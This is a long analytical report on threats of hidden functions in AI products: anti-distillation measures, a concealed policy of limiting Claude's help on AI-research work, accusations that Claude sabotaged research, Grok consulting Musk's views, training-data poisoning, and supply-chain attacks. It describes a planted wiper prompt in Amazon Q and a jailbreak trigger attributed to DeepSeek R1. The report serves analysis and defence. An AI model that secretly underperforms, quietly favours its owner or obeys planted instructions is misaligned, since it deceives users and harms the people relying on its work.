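Most of the defences that developers have described are open restrictions. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning is the most useful material for anyone trying to copy them. In an Anthropic experiment that 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a public coding test, while a model trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8 per cent. A developer can therefore lower a copy's score by several points by showing only summaries, without changing the original model's answers.

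Anthropic prevents new accounts from editing the earlier part of a conversation, a trick that copiers used to extract its models' reasoning. It also blocks other requests aimed at extracting the reasoning, such as asking for a translation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that copiers now collect 90 to 99 per cent less data. OpenAI has taken similar steps. O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

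Neither set of disclosures describes giving copiers false answers. Anthropic did say in February that it was developing safeguards in the model to make its outputs less useful for distillation, but it didn't explain how they would work.

### The invisible limits in Claude Fable 5

A developer has once announced that it would secretly make its model less effective, though for a different purpose. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage about customers who use the model to develop leading language models, for example by building systems to train them. Anthropic said it would limit Claude's effectiveness on such requests, and that these limits "will not be visible to the user".

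According to the passage, Anthropic could rewrite the customer's request before it reached the model, steer the model's internal activity while it worked, or add a small set of retrained weights. It expected these methods to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. The same model had a separate, visible safeguard against distillation, so these methods were aimed at rivals who build models, whether or not they copy Anthropic's.

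Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who called the policy "appalling", and reports fears that it would hamper academic research. Anthropic changed the policy within two days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation for hiding the safeguard. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, whereas an invisible one could be narrower and ready sooner. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It now sends flagged requests to an older model and notifies the user.

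Anthropic's motive is debatable. In the revised text of its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic expresses concern about speeding up other developers whose models pose similar risks without comparable safeguards. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, a commentary on the document, says the motive may have been partly competitive and considers it legitimate either way. Either motive would have led to the same policy.

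The limits were deliberate, and I think they were concealed from the customer's position. Anthropic published that they existed but would have hidden each use of them, so a customer who received weak code could not have known whether the model had tried its best. The policy lasted only two days because Anthropic had published it. If Anthropic had left out the passage describing the limits, outsiders would have had very little chance of noticing them.

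The episode still affected Anthropic's reputation in November. On 24 November 2026, Pietro Schirano, a software entrepreneur who had once worked for Anthropic, posted that Claude models "try to sabotage the work at every stage" when people use them for AI research. *Developers Accuse Claude of Quietly Sabotaging Their Research* (Faisal, 2026) describes how other developers then complained about scrambled data and the wrong code running. Some circulated a passage about invisible interventions that closely resembles the text Anthropic had withdrawn in June.

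Anthropic replied that it had never trained Claude to sabotage work, and that Claude sometimes makes mistakes. It had disclosed that it holds the newer Fable 5.2's ability to speed up AI development at the level of an older model. The evidence for sabotage is weak. According to 虎嗅网's *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究* (2026), the researcher Xinya Du corrected one of the experiments behind the accusation, and the gap shrank to a statistically insignificant 7 per cent. Some accusers also relied on confessions extracted by questioning Claude, but models often produce false confessions under pressure.

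### Could ordinary users be affected?

Visible defences already affect some customers. 许 reports that Anthropic's filter wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1 per cent of requests, and that since 24 September 2026 customers have had to pay for blocked requests, including wrongly blocked ones. Tim Sweeney, the head of the games company Epic, complained in November that Claude had interrupted his work on set theory, and later said he meant the anti-distillation feature.

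Many of the requests a filter flags can be innocent even if its error rate is low. Suppose that 500 out of every million requests come from copiers and that a filter catches all of them. If it also flags 0.1 per cent of the rest, about 1,000 innocent requests are flagged, or two thirds of all flagged requests. Innocent customers can complain or rephrase if their requests are visibly blocked, but they would use a subtly altered answer without noticing the change.

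Resellers make it harder to tell copiers from other customers. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Someone who bought access through such a network could receive answers intended for a copier. Copiers may be the customers least likely to be fooled, since the three agencies report that Chinese developers test the quality of what they receive to detect countermeasures.

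False answers could also spread through a distilled model. If a Chinese developer trained its model on code that an American company had deliberately weakened, everyone who used the Chinese model could get weaker code, including the American businesses that have built products on Qwen and Kimi. There is no evidence that this has happened. But if developers follow the agencies' advice, it will become harder to tell who is responsible for a flaw in a distilled model.

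### Staff who act alone

A company can also be the victim of its own employees. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training. Chinese media reported that the intern, a doctoral student, was unhappy with how the team allocated computing power. ByteDance said its commercial models were unaffected and that rumours of damage to 8,000 chips and losses of tens of millions of dollars were greatly exaggerated. It later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. He reportedly denied responsibility.

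This was sabotage of a project and left no hidden function for customers to encounter. But it shows that a junior person with a private grievance can have enough access to corrupt training without help from a state or competitor. A more patient person with the same access might have added a hidden behaviour instead of causing failures that colleagues would notice.

In 2025, two changes that xAI described as unauthorised reached the public version of its chatbot, Grok. In February, users found hidden instructions for Grok to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had made the change without approval. In May, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations, which xAI attributed to a change that had bypassed its review process. The company then began publishing Grok's instructions.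 Both changes were crude enough for users to notice within days.

### Grok and Elon Musk's opinions

The Grok 4 episode of July 2025 is harder to interpret. When users asked the model for its own view on subjects such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it sometimes searched Musk's posts on X, his social network, before answering. According to xAI, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, so it looked for what its maker, xAI, or Musk had said in order to align itself with them. xAI changed the hidden instructions to tell Grok to form its views independently.

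Users could see the searches in the record Grok displayed of its work, which counts against concealment. But xAI had not told customers to expect them, and someone who read only the final answer would not have known where it came from.

The evidence on intent is also mixed. The instructions that users extracted from Grok at the time contained no order to consult Musk, which fits xAI's account. But a preference for Musk's views could also come from training, and xAI has not published the training data that could settle the matter. Musk had a motive to influence Grok's political answers, since he had publicly complained about them and promised to retrain it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* cites the behaviour, without naming Grok, as evidence that secret loyalties deserve urgent research. The behaviour is better evidence that a model can come to favour its owner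 without being ordered to than it is proof of a secret loyalty, because the model showed what it was doing.

### Do executives face weaker checks?

Banerjee and Aarne argue that executives deserve more scrutiny than other insiders. Senior leaders can override security controls and may influence the internal reviews meant to catch misuse. The temptation to misuse a model would be greatest if one company suddenly gained a large lead in AI. A chief executive could then use a secretly loyal model to shape public debate or government policy. Banerjee and Aarne cite Volkswagen, the energy company Enron and the blood-testing company Theranos as evidence that concentrated power without accountability is dangerous.

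Executives rarely train models themselves, so they would need engineers, any of whom could refuse or talk. Banerjee and Aarne point out that junior researchers have direct access to training data and weights and attract less attention than their bosses. Yet many people at Volkswagen knew about the software or helped to hide it, and it stayed secret for about seven years. Executives may also need fewer human accomplices if they can direct AI agents to prepare the training data.

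Another reply is that there are few suspects. An auditor who fears a loyalty to the chief executive can test for it by giving the model realistic chances to help that person in ways that harm others. Customers can also compare the model with those of other companies, which are unlikely to be loyal to the same executive. However, these checks depend on auditors whom the executive doesn't control, and they would be less effective against a model that recognises tests.

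The law is unclear for both executives and junior staff. In the United States, the Economic Espionage Act covers insiders who work for a foreign government. Banerjee and Aarne expect prosecutors to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in other cases but know of no court that has applied it to an employee who tampered with a model through legitimate access. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed that law, ruling that misusing information one is entitled to see does not by itself break it. The argument about executives seems right where one person controls both the company and its reviewers, and weaker where an independent board or outside auditor can inspect the work.

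### What restrains companies

Under fraud and consumer law, selling a product while concealing something that would matter to the buyer can be illegal even if the product works. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive omissions, and it sued Volkswagen over its "clean diesel" advertising. A start-up has little money for fines, but its founders can go to prison. Elizabeth Holmes of Theranos was sentenced to more than 11 years for defrauding investors. Companies can reduce their legal risk by disclosing a function in a long document that few customers read.

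**Lawsuits.** A court can order a company to hand over internal messages, which are the best evidence of intent. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public years of private emails between its founders. But many customers have signed contracts that send disputes to private arbitration, where documents are less likely to become public. Documents are also harder to get from Chinese companies, because China's Data Security Law forbids them to give data stored in China to a foreign court without official approval.

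**Whistleblowers.** Employees exposed Greyball and Theranos. In August 2015, a Volkswagen employee defied instructions and told Californian regulators how the software worked, shortly before the company's formal admission. A California law that took effect in 2026 protects some staff at large AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but giving a few customers worse code would probably not qualify as one. Whistleblowing may be less likely at a start-up, where fewer people know the secret and many of them own shares.

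Outside researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring its cars' emissions in ordinary use. Rare behaviour is much harder to catch this way. If a hidden function affects 0.03 per cent of an AI product's traffic, a customer who tests it with 1,000 typical requests has only about a one in four chance of including an affected one, and would still have to recognise it.

A company accused of hiding a function in its AI product can lose customers, although a business that has built its software around one model will find it expensive to leave. A start-up may not survive a scandal, but one that is about to fail anyway has less to lose. A government can also shut a foreign company out of the country's market, as happened to Huawei, whether or not anyone proves the accusation.

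| Restraint | Large vendor | Start-up | Foreign firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and consumer law | Strong | Moderate; fines may go unpaid | Strong if it has staff or assets in the country, otherwise weak |
| Lawsuits | Strong, except where contracts require arbitration | Moderate; it may go bankrupt first | Weak if its home country blocks the release of documents |
| Whistleblowers | Moderate to strong; many people may know | Weak to moderate | Weak if its government orders secrecy |
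| Customers' tests | Moderate; many testers, but usually no access to the weights | Weak; few people test its products | Strong for popular open-weight models, weak for hosted ones |
| Lost trade | Moderate; customers find it hard to leave | Strong, unless it is already failing | Strong, even without proof |

Volkswagen was a foreign firm in the United States, but it had sales, staff and factories there that American authorities could reach. American prosecutors charged its former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, in 2018, but he remained in Germany, which doesn't extradite its citizens to the United States. An AI company that sells access over the internet may have no office or employees in its customers' country, and then the main remaining restraint is the threat of losing that market.

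## Hacktivists and lone protesters

Hacktivists and lone protesters usually need somebody to find the function they hide in a product, because they want to punish an opponent, expose a weakness or make a political point. Discovery would hurt a company or intelligence agency that hid one. Hacktivists and protesters still have to conceal the function until it reaches users, but that may take only hours or days.

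So a protester has little reason to spend two years earning a volunteer project's trust, as Jia Tan did with XZ Utils. Most choose something quick and public, such as a web page or a package they already maintain. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes an account in which a technology journalist spent 20 minutes writing a web page with a made-up ranking of journalists at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours. Although the title suggests the page entered their training data, the chatbots almost certainly found it by searching the web, since developers don't retrain their models in a day.

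Publicity makes attribution easier because protesters tend to claim what they did or use an account that people already know, although a claim can be false or anonymous. But defenders get less time to respond, because a protester's hidden function can do all its damage on the first day, while a spy's may sit in a product for months before it does serious harm.

### node-ipc

In March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the programmer Brandon Nozaki Miller sabotaged node-ipc, a free package that lets programs exchange data. He maintained the package, so he didn't have to break in. Developers downloaded it about a million times a week. It was ordinary software, but AI products depend on many packages like it.

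*Alert* (2022), by Snyk, a company that tracks flaws in such packages, reproduces the code that Miller added on 7 March. The code waited up to a second, then used a random number to decide whether to continue, which it did about three times in eight. If it continued, it looked up the country of the computer's internet address. If the country was Russia or Belarus, it tried to replace the contents of every file it could reach with a heart emoji. Miller had encoded the country names so that a reader wouldn't spot them, and the documentation didn't mention the change.

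He removed the code after about 15 hours. Later versions put an anti-war message on the user's desktop instead. On 15 March he added this milder code to the version that most projects relied on, and it reached users of the Unity game engine. Unity released a fix the next day.

Snyk confirmed that the destructive code had affected some users, but CNCF's *npm Library 'node-ipc' Sabotaged with npm Library 'peacenotwar' in Protest* lists the number of victims as unknown. Miller said he hadn't meant to overwrite files, according to CPO Magazine. This is hard to believe, because the code checked for two countries and then overwrote files. Snyk (2026) treats a theft of login credentials through the same package in May 2026 as a separate incident.

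### Amazon Q

In July 2025 an intruder planted a destructive instruction in Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant for the editor Visual Studio Code. The instruction was to return the computer to "a near-factory state" and erase files and anything the user stored in the cloud, according to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. The intruder didn't alter the model but relied on it to obey the text.

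SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025) reports the intruder's claim that they submitted a proposed change to the product's public code on 13 July and received "admin credentials on a silver platter". AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the incident to an access token with broader permissions than it should have had. The intruder used the token to add code to the repository, and an automatic process included that code in the 17 July release. Both accounts could be true if the proposed change exposed the token, but AWS doesn't describe how the intruder got it.

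The product had more than 950,000 installations, according to CyberInsider, and the bad version stayed available for at least 48 hours before Amazon replaced it on 19 July. AWS found that a syntax error had stopped the malicious code from running, so it changed nothing on customers' systems.

The intruder told 404 Media that they wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater" and that they could have done much more damage. This was a fairly harmless stunt if they broke the code on purpose, but otherwise only a programming mistake protected Amazon's customers. AWS published its bulletin on 23 July, four days after the fixed version came out, and told customers to stop using the compromised one.

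### Did Pliny backdoor DeepSeek R1?

Banerjee and Aarne write that Pliny the Liberator "successfully backdoored" DeepSeek R1 by placing text in public code repositories. The original account, *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), supports a weaker claim.

Pliny had published a repository of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, for more than 25 models. In January 2025, the month DeepSeek released R1, it emerged that the model would drop its rules if a prompt told it to research what Pliny says about "liberating" AI and then liberate itself. This worked without an internet connection, so Figueroa and Pliny concluded that R1's training data had included the repository. The text must therefore have gone online before the release, probably in 2024.

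Their conclusion is plausible, because developers routinely train on public code. But Figueroa and Pliny give no success rate and no evidence from DeepSeek's training data. They also don't report the easy check of replacing Pliny's name in the prompt with an invented one. R1 might have followed many prompts of this kind. Unit 42's *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek* describes bypassing the safeguards of DeepSeek's models at significant rates with little or no expertise. R1 could also have learned about Pliny from other people's posts and followed the prompt on that basis.

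Even if R1 did train on the repository, "backdoor" is the wrong word for a published jailbreak that ended up in the training data. An intruder hides a backdoor from the developer, but Pliny openly presented the repository as a collection of jailbreaks, and the account contains no evidence that Pliny designed a trigger for R1. The user also asks outright for the behaviour that follows.

According to The Stack, Pliny claimed at about the same time to have "seeded" jailbreak text on the internet months earlier, which suggests some intent to influence models. But the claim concerned Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max, which found the text through its search tool and hadn't necessarily trained on it. The R1 episode is therefore weak evidence that one outsider can poison a commercial model, and a doubtful exception to Semgrep's finding that no such attack on a widely used open model is publicly known.

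### Poison Fountain

Some protesters want to make AI models worse in general. Poison Fountain, which came to public attention in January 2026, is a web service that generates text and code with deliberate errors. Website owners who support it set their servers to recognise AI crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training, and send them this faulty text and code.

In *Poison Fountain*, a Hacker News discussion started by atomic128, a commenter quoted the project's statement of purpose, which calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and says, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Another posted a sample, a satellite program that gives the Earth's radius as 7,381 kilometres instead of 6,371 and subtracts the satellite's altitude where it should add it. Futurism repeats a claim by The Register's source that the project's members work for major American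 AI companies.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tested whether this material could get into training data. They read 322 of the service's documents and found errors in 68 per cent. They then ran a larger sample through published filters that developers use to clean their data. The filter for code checks its form and not whether it is correct, so 93.6 per cent of the code passed, compared with 95 per cent of ordinary code from GitHub. The percentage of text documents that passed varied widely between three sets of filters, as the table shows.

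| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0 | 50.8 | 0.1 |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7 | 15.3 | 0.2 |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3 | 55.3 | 0.2 |

Most Poison Fountain text reads like technical documentation, and the filters removed it for its format, not its errors.

But very little of it seems to be reaching the filters. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many AI developers train on, stored only 14 documents from Poison Fountain in the first half of 2026, all from its developer's own address. Zhang and colleagues checked one independent website that had installed the service and found no record of it in the archive. AI companies' own crawlers may have collected more, but the companies don't publish what they collect.

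Zhang and colleagues trained no models on Poison Fountain's material, and there is no public evidence that it has made a commercial model worse. The 250-document experiment is weak evidence that the project would work, because its documents all taught the same response to one trigger. Poison Fountain's errors are different each time, so a model has no single pattern to learn from them.

### Posting one message in many places

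A campaign could instead repeat one claim in the comments under web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds by simulation, without posting on real sites. They found comments on 3.4 per cent of a sample of archived pages. When they replaced these with their own text, 71.9 per cent of it survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of the resulting documents passed the filters. For a randomly chosen page, the chance of success is

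0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, a protester would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training data. A protester who skipped pages without comments would need to try only about 6,300, if every site accepted the comment and the archive then collected every page. One person with a program for posting comments could do that.

Changing the finished product is harder. Graf and colleagues trained small models on text that favoured one brand over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.1 per cent of the training data, the largest model preferred the favoured brand in 71.5 per cent of tests, compared with 52.5 per cent for a clean model. Further training to turn the model into an assistant shrank the gap from 19 points to less than 3. Smaller models kept more of the effect, which suggests that it might fade further in larger commercial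 models, but the largest model tested had only 1.3 billion parameters.

### Nightshade

Many artists object to companies training image generators on their work without permission. Nightshade, a free tool that researchers at the University of Chicago released in January 2024, lets them retaliate. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains how it works. For example, the tool can make small changes to a picture of a dog so that people still see a dog but a model in training picks up features of a cat. With enough such pictures, the model learns the wrong meaning for "dog", and the damage can spread to related words such as "wolf".

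Zhang and colleagues cite a result in which fewer than 100 altered images corrupted a prompt in the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness* reports more than 8.8 million downloads of Nightshade and its companion Glaze, which stops models from imitating an artist's style.

Nightshade's makers say they want to make unlicensed images so costly to use that companies pay artists instead, and that they don't want to break models. Their moral case is better than Poison Fountain's, since an altered picture does nothing to a developer who doesn't train on it. People who use the resulting image generator could still get bad pictures, but those are less dangerous than wrong code.

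Developers can probably remove the changes easily. In *LightShed* (2025), researchers used the artists' tools to make examples and trained a detector on them. The detector caught 99.98 per cent of Nightshade images without flagging any clean ones, and the method also removes the changes. The researchers published it to warn artists about the tools' weaknesses, according to the University of Cambridge. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary image-editing models can remove such protection, and that attempts to design protection that resists them failed.

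Artists also can't update a picture that a company has already copied, but the company can later clean it with newer tools. There is no public evidence that Nightshade has damaged a current commercial model. Nightshade may still deter some smaller developers from taking artists' work.

### What holds protesters back

Paxton-Fear poisoned an open-weight model for less than $100, so money is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. Access is a bigger one, because most protesters can't reach a large developer's private data or weights. They depend on a mistake such as Amazon's or on help from volunteers.

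Volunteers appear to be scarce. Zhang and colleagues found 3,312 posts about actions against AI in 25 Reddit communities, and only 151 involved data poisoning. Poison Fountain's developer wrote more than half of the posts in the project's own community. Recruiting in public also reveals where the poison is, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI developers use such announcements to decide which sources to distrust.

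These campaigns may also hurt the wrong developers. Graf and colleagues note that attackers can plan more precisely against models whose developers publish their data and filters. Those developers include universities and non-profits, while the large companies that protesters most want to hurt keep such details secret.

Sabotage can also alienate a protester's own side. Snyk supported Ukraine and had stopped doing business in Russia, but it still classed Miller's code as a security vulnerability and advised developers to avoid node-ipc entirely. It asked whether anyone would trust him again with the more than 40 other packages he maintained. Open Source Initiative's *Open source 'protestware' harms Open Source* accepts anti-war messages as a creative form of protest but criticises code that wipes data. Miller's code could also have destroyed the files of people who opposed the war, because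 an internet address in Russia or Belarus is a poor guide to someone's politics.

### Sympathetic employees and false hacktivists

An employee who shares a protester's views may already have the access that outsiders lack. Banerjee and Aarne include ideologically motivated staff among the insiders they rate as moderately likely to attack a model. If Poison Fountain's members do work for AI companies, they could do far more damage from inside than by feeding poisoned data to crawlers, but there is no sign that they have tried. An employee has more reason than an anonymous outsider to keep quiet about an attack, because the company can work out who had access.

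A state can also pose as a hacktivist. In 2016 someone claiming to be a lone Romanian hacker called Guccifer 2.0 published documents stolen from the US Democratic Party. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with inventing the character. In 2023 a group called CyberAv3ngers broke into Israeli-made equipment at American water plants and left anti-Israel messages. The US government linked the group to Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

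A claim of responsibility is weak evidence unless it fits the method used. A protester has little use for a function that secretly copies a customer's files for a year, so an investigator should suspect a spy or a thief even if a protest group claims responsibility.

### Terrorist groups

Banerjee and Aarne rate terrorist organisations as moderately likely to attempt an attack on a model, though less likely than states to succeed. Like hacktivists, these groups usually want publicity and have little money or inside access, so Banerjee and Aarne expect them to try crude poisoning of public data. But terrorists are willing to kill, and public revulsion deters them less. Some of their aims, such as making American military drones malfunction, would require a hidden function to go unnoticed until a battle. Foreign groups risk retaliation that could destroy them, while domestic ones face prosecution.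 Banerjee and Aarne cite no case of a terrorist group trying to tamper with an AI model. The rating may be too high for the near future, because a group that wants attention can get it more reliably from a conventional attack than from poisoned documents that may never affect a model.

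## Criminal groups

Criminal groups tamper with AI products for money, and almost every recorded attack has changed the software around a model rather than the model's own behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne don't consider criminals among the most likely to attack a model. They argue that altering a model is too demanding for the payoff, which is small compared with that of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), data theft or stealing the model's weights.

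The point about difficulty is weaker now that Paxton-Fear has poisoned an open-weight model for less than $100. The point about money remains more convincing. A gang that plants a flaw in a coding assistant has to wait for customers to use it to write programs, then find the flawed programs, break into them and look for something worth selling. Copying passwords straight from programmers' computers avoids most of those steps.

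### Changing what a model has learned

There is no well-known case of a criminal group planting a backdoor in a language model to make money. One could have gone unnoticed, although the victim of a profitable theft usually tries to find out how it happened.

Kaspersky's *Trojans in AI models* describes the nearest recorded case, attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter, which keeps learning while it is in use. The attackers marked tens of thousands of spam emails as legitimate so that the filter would let more spam through. They needed only email accounts, and any success would have benefited them as soon as they sent the next batch of spam. Kaspersky doesn't say whether the attempts worked.

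Filters like this may be an exception to Banerjee and Aarne's argument, which concerns the most advanced general-purpose models. Criminals have a direct interest in fooling any model that keeps them from making money, and they don't need to find a buyer to benefit from it. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* gives the example of a fraud detector that misses fraudulent payments because someone tampered with its training data. It also cites a study in which researchers got a malware detector to classify malicious programs as harmless.

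### Model files, add-ons and fake apps

Attacks on the software around models are much more common. The table lists the best-known ones.

| Attack | Known reach | Time until discovery | What the attacker could take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face model files, February 2024 | About 100 models; victims unknown | Unknown | Control of the computer, for about a fifth of the models |
| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | About 1,500 downloads a week | About a week | A copy of every email sent |
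| OpenClaw add-ons, early 2026 | 341 add-ons; victims unknown | Days | Passwords and cryptocurrency |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Over 119,000 downloads | 1 hour 19 minutes | Passwords and cloud logins |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | About 49,000 downloads | About 1 hour 20 minutes | Cloud logins and keys to AI services |

Malicious model files often use pickle, a Python format for saving data, because its instructions for rebuilding the data can start any program the attacker chooses. In *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, Verma and Patel cite a study in which the security company JFrog found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face. Not all of these files came from criminals. JFrog traced one of the 2024 models to an address on a South Korean research network and suspected that its author was a researcher. The count is therefore better evidence of how easily malicious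 code gets onto the site than of how much crime takes place there.

The package postmark-mcp was an unofficial tool that let AI agents send email through Postmark, a commercial mail service. Its publisher released 15 harmless versions, then added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. Koi Security, the company that found the line, estimated that about 300 organisations were using the package. Business email often contains invoices and password-reset links, but nobody has established what the publisher did with the copies or whether the motive was money.

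OpenClaw is a free AI agent that runs on the user's own computer, where it can read messages and run commands. Users extend it with add-ons, which consist largely of written instructions. In February 2026 Koi Security checked all 2,857 add-ons in the public marketplace, found 341 malicious ones, and linked 335 of those to a single campaign. Many posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers, and included instructions to install another program first. On Macs, that program was Atomic Stealer, password-stealing malware that criminals rent by the month.

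Some criminals disguise malware as an AI product and supply no AI at all. In 2025 Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, described a group that advertised fake AI video generators on Facebook and LinkedIn. A sample of about 120 adverts had reached 2.3 million people in the European Union, though most of them presumably never clicked. Visitors who asked for a video received a program that stole logins and card details. The same year, Cisco's researchers found ransomware posing as an AI sales tool, with a demand for $50,000. In these cases the criminals build the product themselves and need to hide its function only until the victim opens the file.

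### The first LiteLLM attack

LiteLLM is a free package that lets a program use more than 100 language models through one interface. It makes a good target because a computer that runs it often holds keys to several AI services as well as cloud logins.

The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM started with Trivy, a free security scanner that LiteLLM used to check its own software. A criminal group known as TeamPCP had tampered with Trivy, which exposed a token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes how the attackers bypassed the normal release process and uploaded two altered versions directly. The added code searched the computer it ran on for passwords and keys, encrypted them and sent them to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's own. In the second version, the code ran whenever Python started, even if the user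 was running an unrelated program.

LiteLLM says the altered versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes, which is more believable. The altered versions were downloaded 119,000 times. Over 40 minutes, that would be almost 3,000 downloads a minute, while all versions of LiteLLM together average about 1,700. Over 2 hours 32 minutes, it would be about 780. Automated systems probably made many of these downloads, so the number of victims is smaller.

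According to Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys*, a bug made the attackers' malicious code start endless copies of itself, which crashed a machine and led to the code's discovery.

Some accounts exaggerate the damage done by the altered LiteLLM versions. *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) reports that the attack on LiteLLM took keys and other secrets from more than 2,500 organisations. The number comes from CloudSEK, a security company that obtained about 434,000 of the files the attackers had captured. The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) notes that CloudSEK's totals measure potential exposure rather than count victims. SOCRadar found that 95 per cent of the organisations were already in the files before the altered LiteLLM versions appeared. If so, LiteLLM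 first exposed only about 125 of them, and the attackers reached the rest earlier, in a collection run that began with Trivy.

The campaign as a whole was still very large. Kurmi (2026) counted 78,330 secrets stolen from 2,186 organisations in five days. Australian police, quoted in Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks*, estimate that the group hit more than 1,000 organisations and stole over 500,000 credentials in all. They estimate the worldwide cost of repairing the damage at hundreds of millions of dollars.

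### From a leaked key to cash

The second LiteLLM attack, in October 2026, is the easiest to follow step by step because Wang (2026) published the company's findings two days later in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*.

In May, LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff removed the file containing the key but didn't cancel the key. On 10 October an intruder used it to enter the tool and found a login token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub account, which gave the intruder full control of the company's code stored there. The intruder then stole two engineers' tokens.

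The intruder next had to publish an altered version. LiteLLM normally required approval from an account tied to a device in its office, but that same week it had relaxed the rule to release fixes faster, so any two engineers could publish. The intruder tried to get a change to the release system approved and failed, then used the owner's token to switch off the protection and point the system at a malicious copy of the code. The intruder started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

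The altered version of LiteLLM appeared on 21 October at 11:40 UTC, and PyPI had frozen it by 13:23. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) reports that the altered version stole cloud credentials, developers' secrets and keys to AI services, among other things. Martin's *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (2026) reports that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen logins for Amazon's cloud service to find out which AI models each account could use.

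Wiz, a security company owned by Google, recognised this as "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models on someone else's account and the owner pays the bill. Sysdig, the company that named the practice in 2024, estimated that a single stolen account could cost its owner more than $46,000 a day. The thief can use the models or sell access to them at a discount. In the October case, nobody has identified the attacker and no organisation has publicly confirmed a loss, so the link between access and money is inferred from how such thefts usually work.

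TeamPCP had several ways to make money from stolen access. Krebs describes it as a loose community that extorts its victims, and one close associate sells stolen company data. In May 2026 TeamPCP offered $1,000 in cryptocurrency to whoever could carry out the largest attack with its published code, measured by downloads of the altered packages. It also offered to buy any useful access that contestants obtained. Stolen keys could be worth more when used to alter further packages, whose users then lose their own keys. The group claimed to have reached 3,800 code repositories at GitHub in this way, after a GitHub developer installed an extension it had tampered with.

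Australian police charged two alleged members of TeamPCP in August. Martin (2026), in *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*, reports that one of them is accused of dealing with proceeds of crime worth $100,000 or more. That is a minimum for one person, so the group may have earned much more, but its victims probably lost far more than it gained.

Attacks of this kind continued after the arrests, against LiteLLM in October and Microsoft's agent package in November.

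### Why criminals hurry and make noise

Stolen credentials lose their value as soon as the victim replaces them. LiteLLM told everyone who had installed the October version to change every password and key accessible from the affected computer. The malicious code can copy most of what it wants soon after installation, so another month on the same computer adds little. The attacker gains more by reaching many computers at once, but then more people might notice. PyPI received 13 reports about the March versions, the first after little more than an hour.

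An intelligence agency gains more the longer it can keep reading a target's documents. Russia's SVR therefore made its SolarWinds code wait before acting, and ignored most of the customers who had installed it. TeamPCP's code, by contrast, immediately stole what it could from everyone who installed it.

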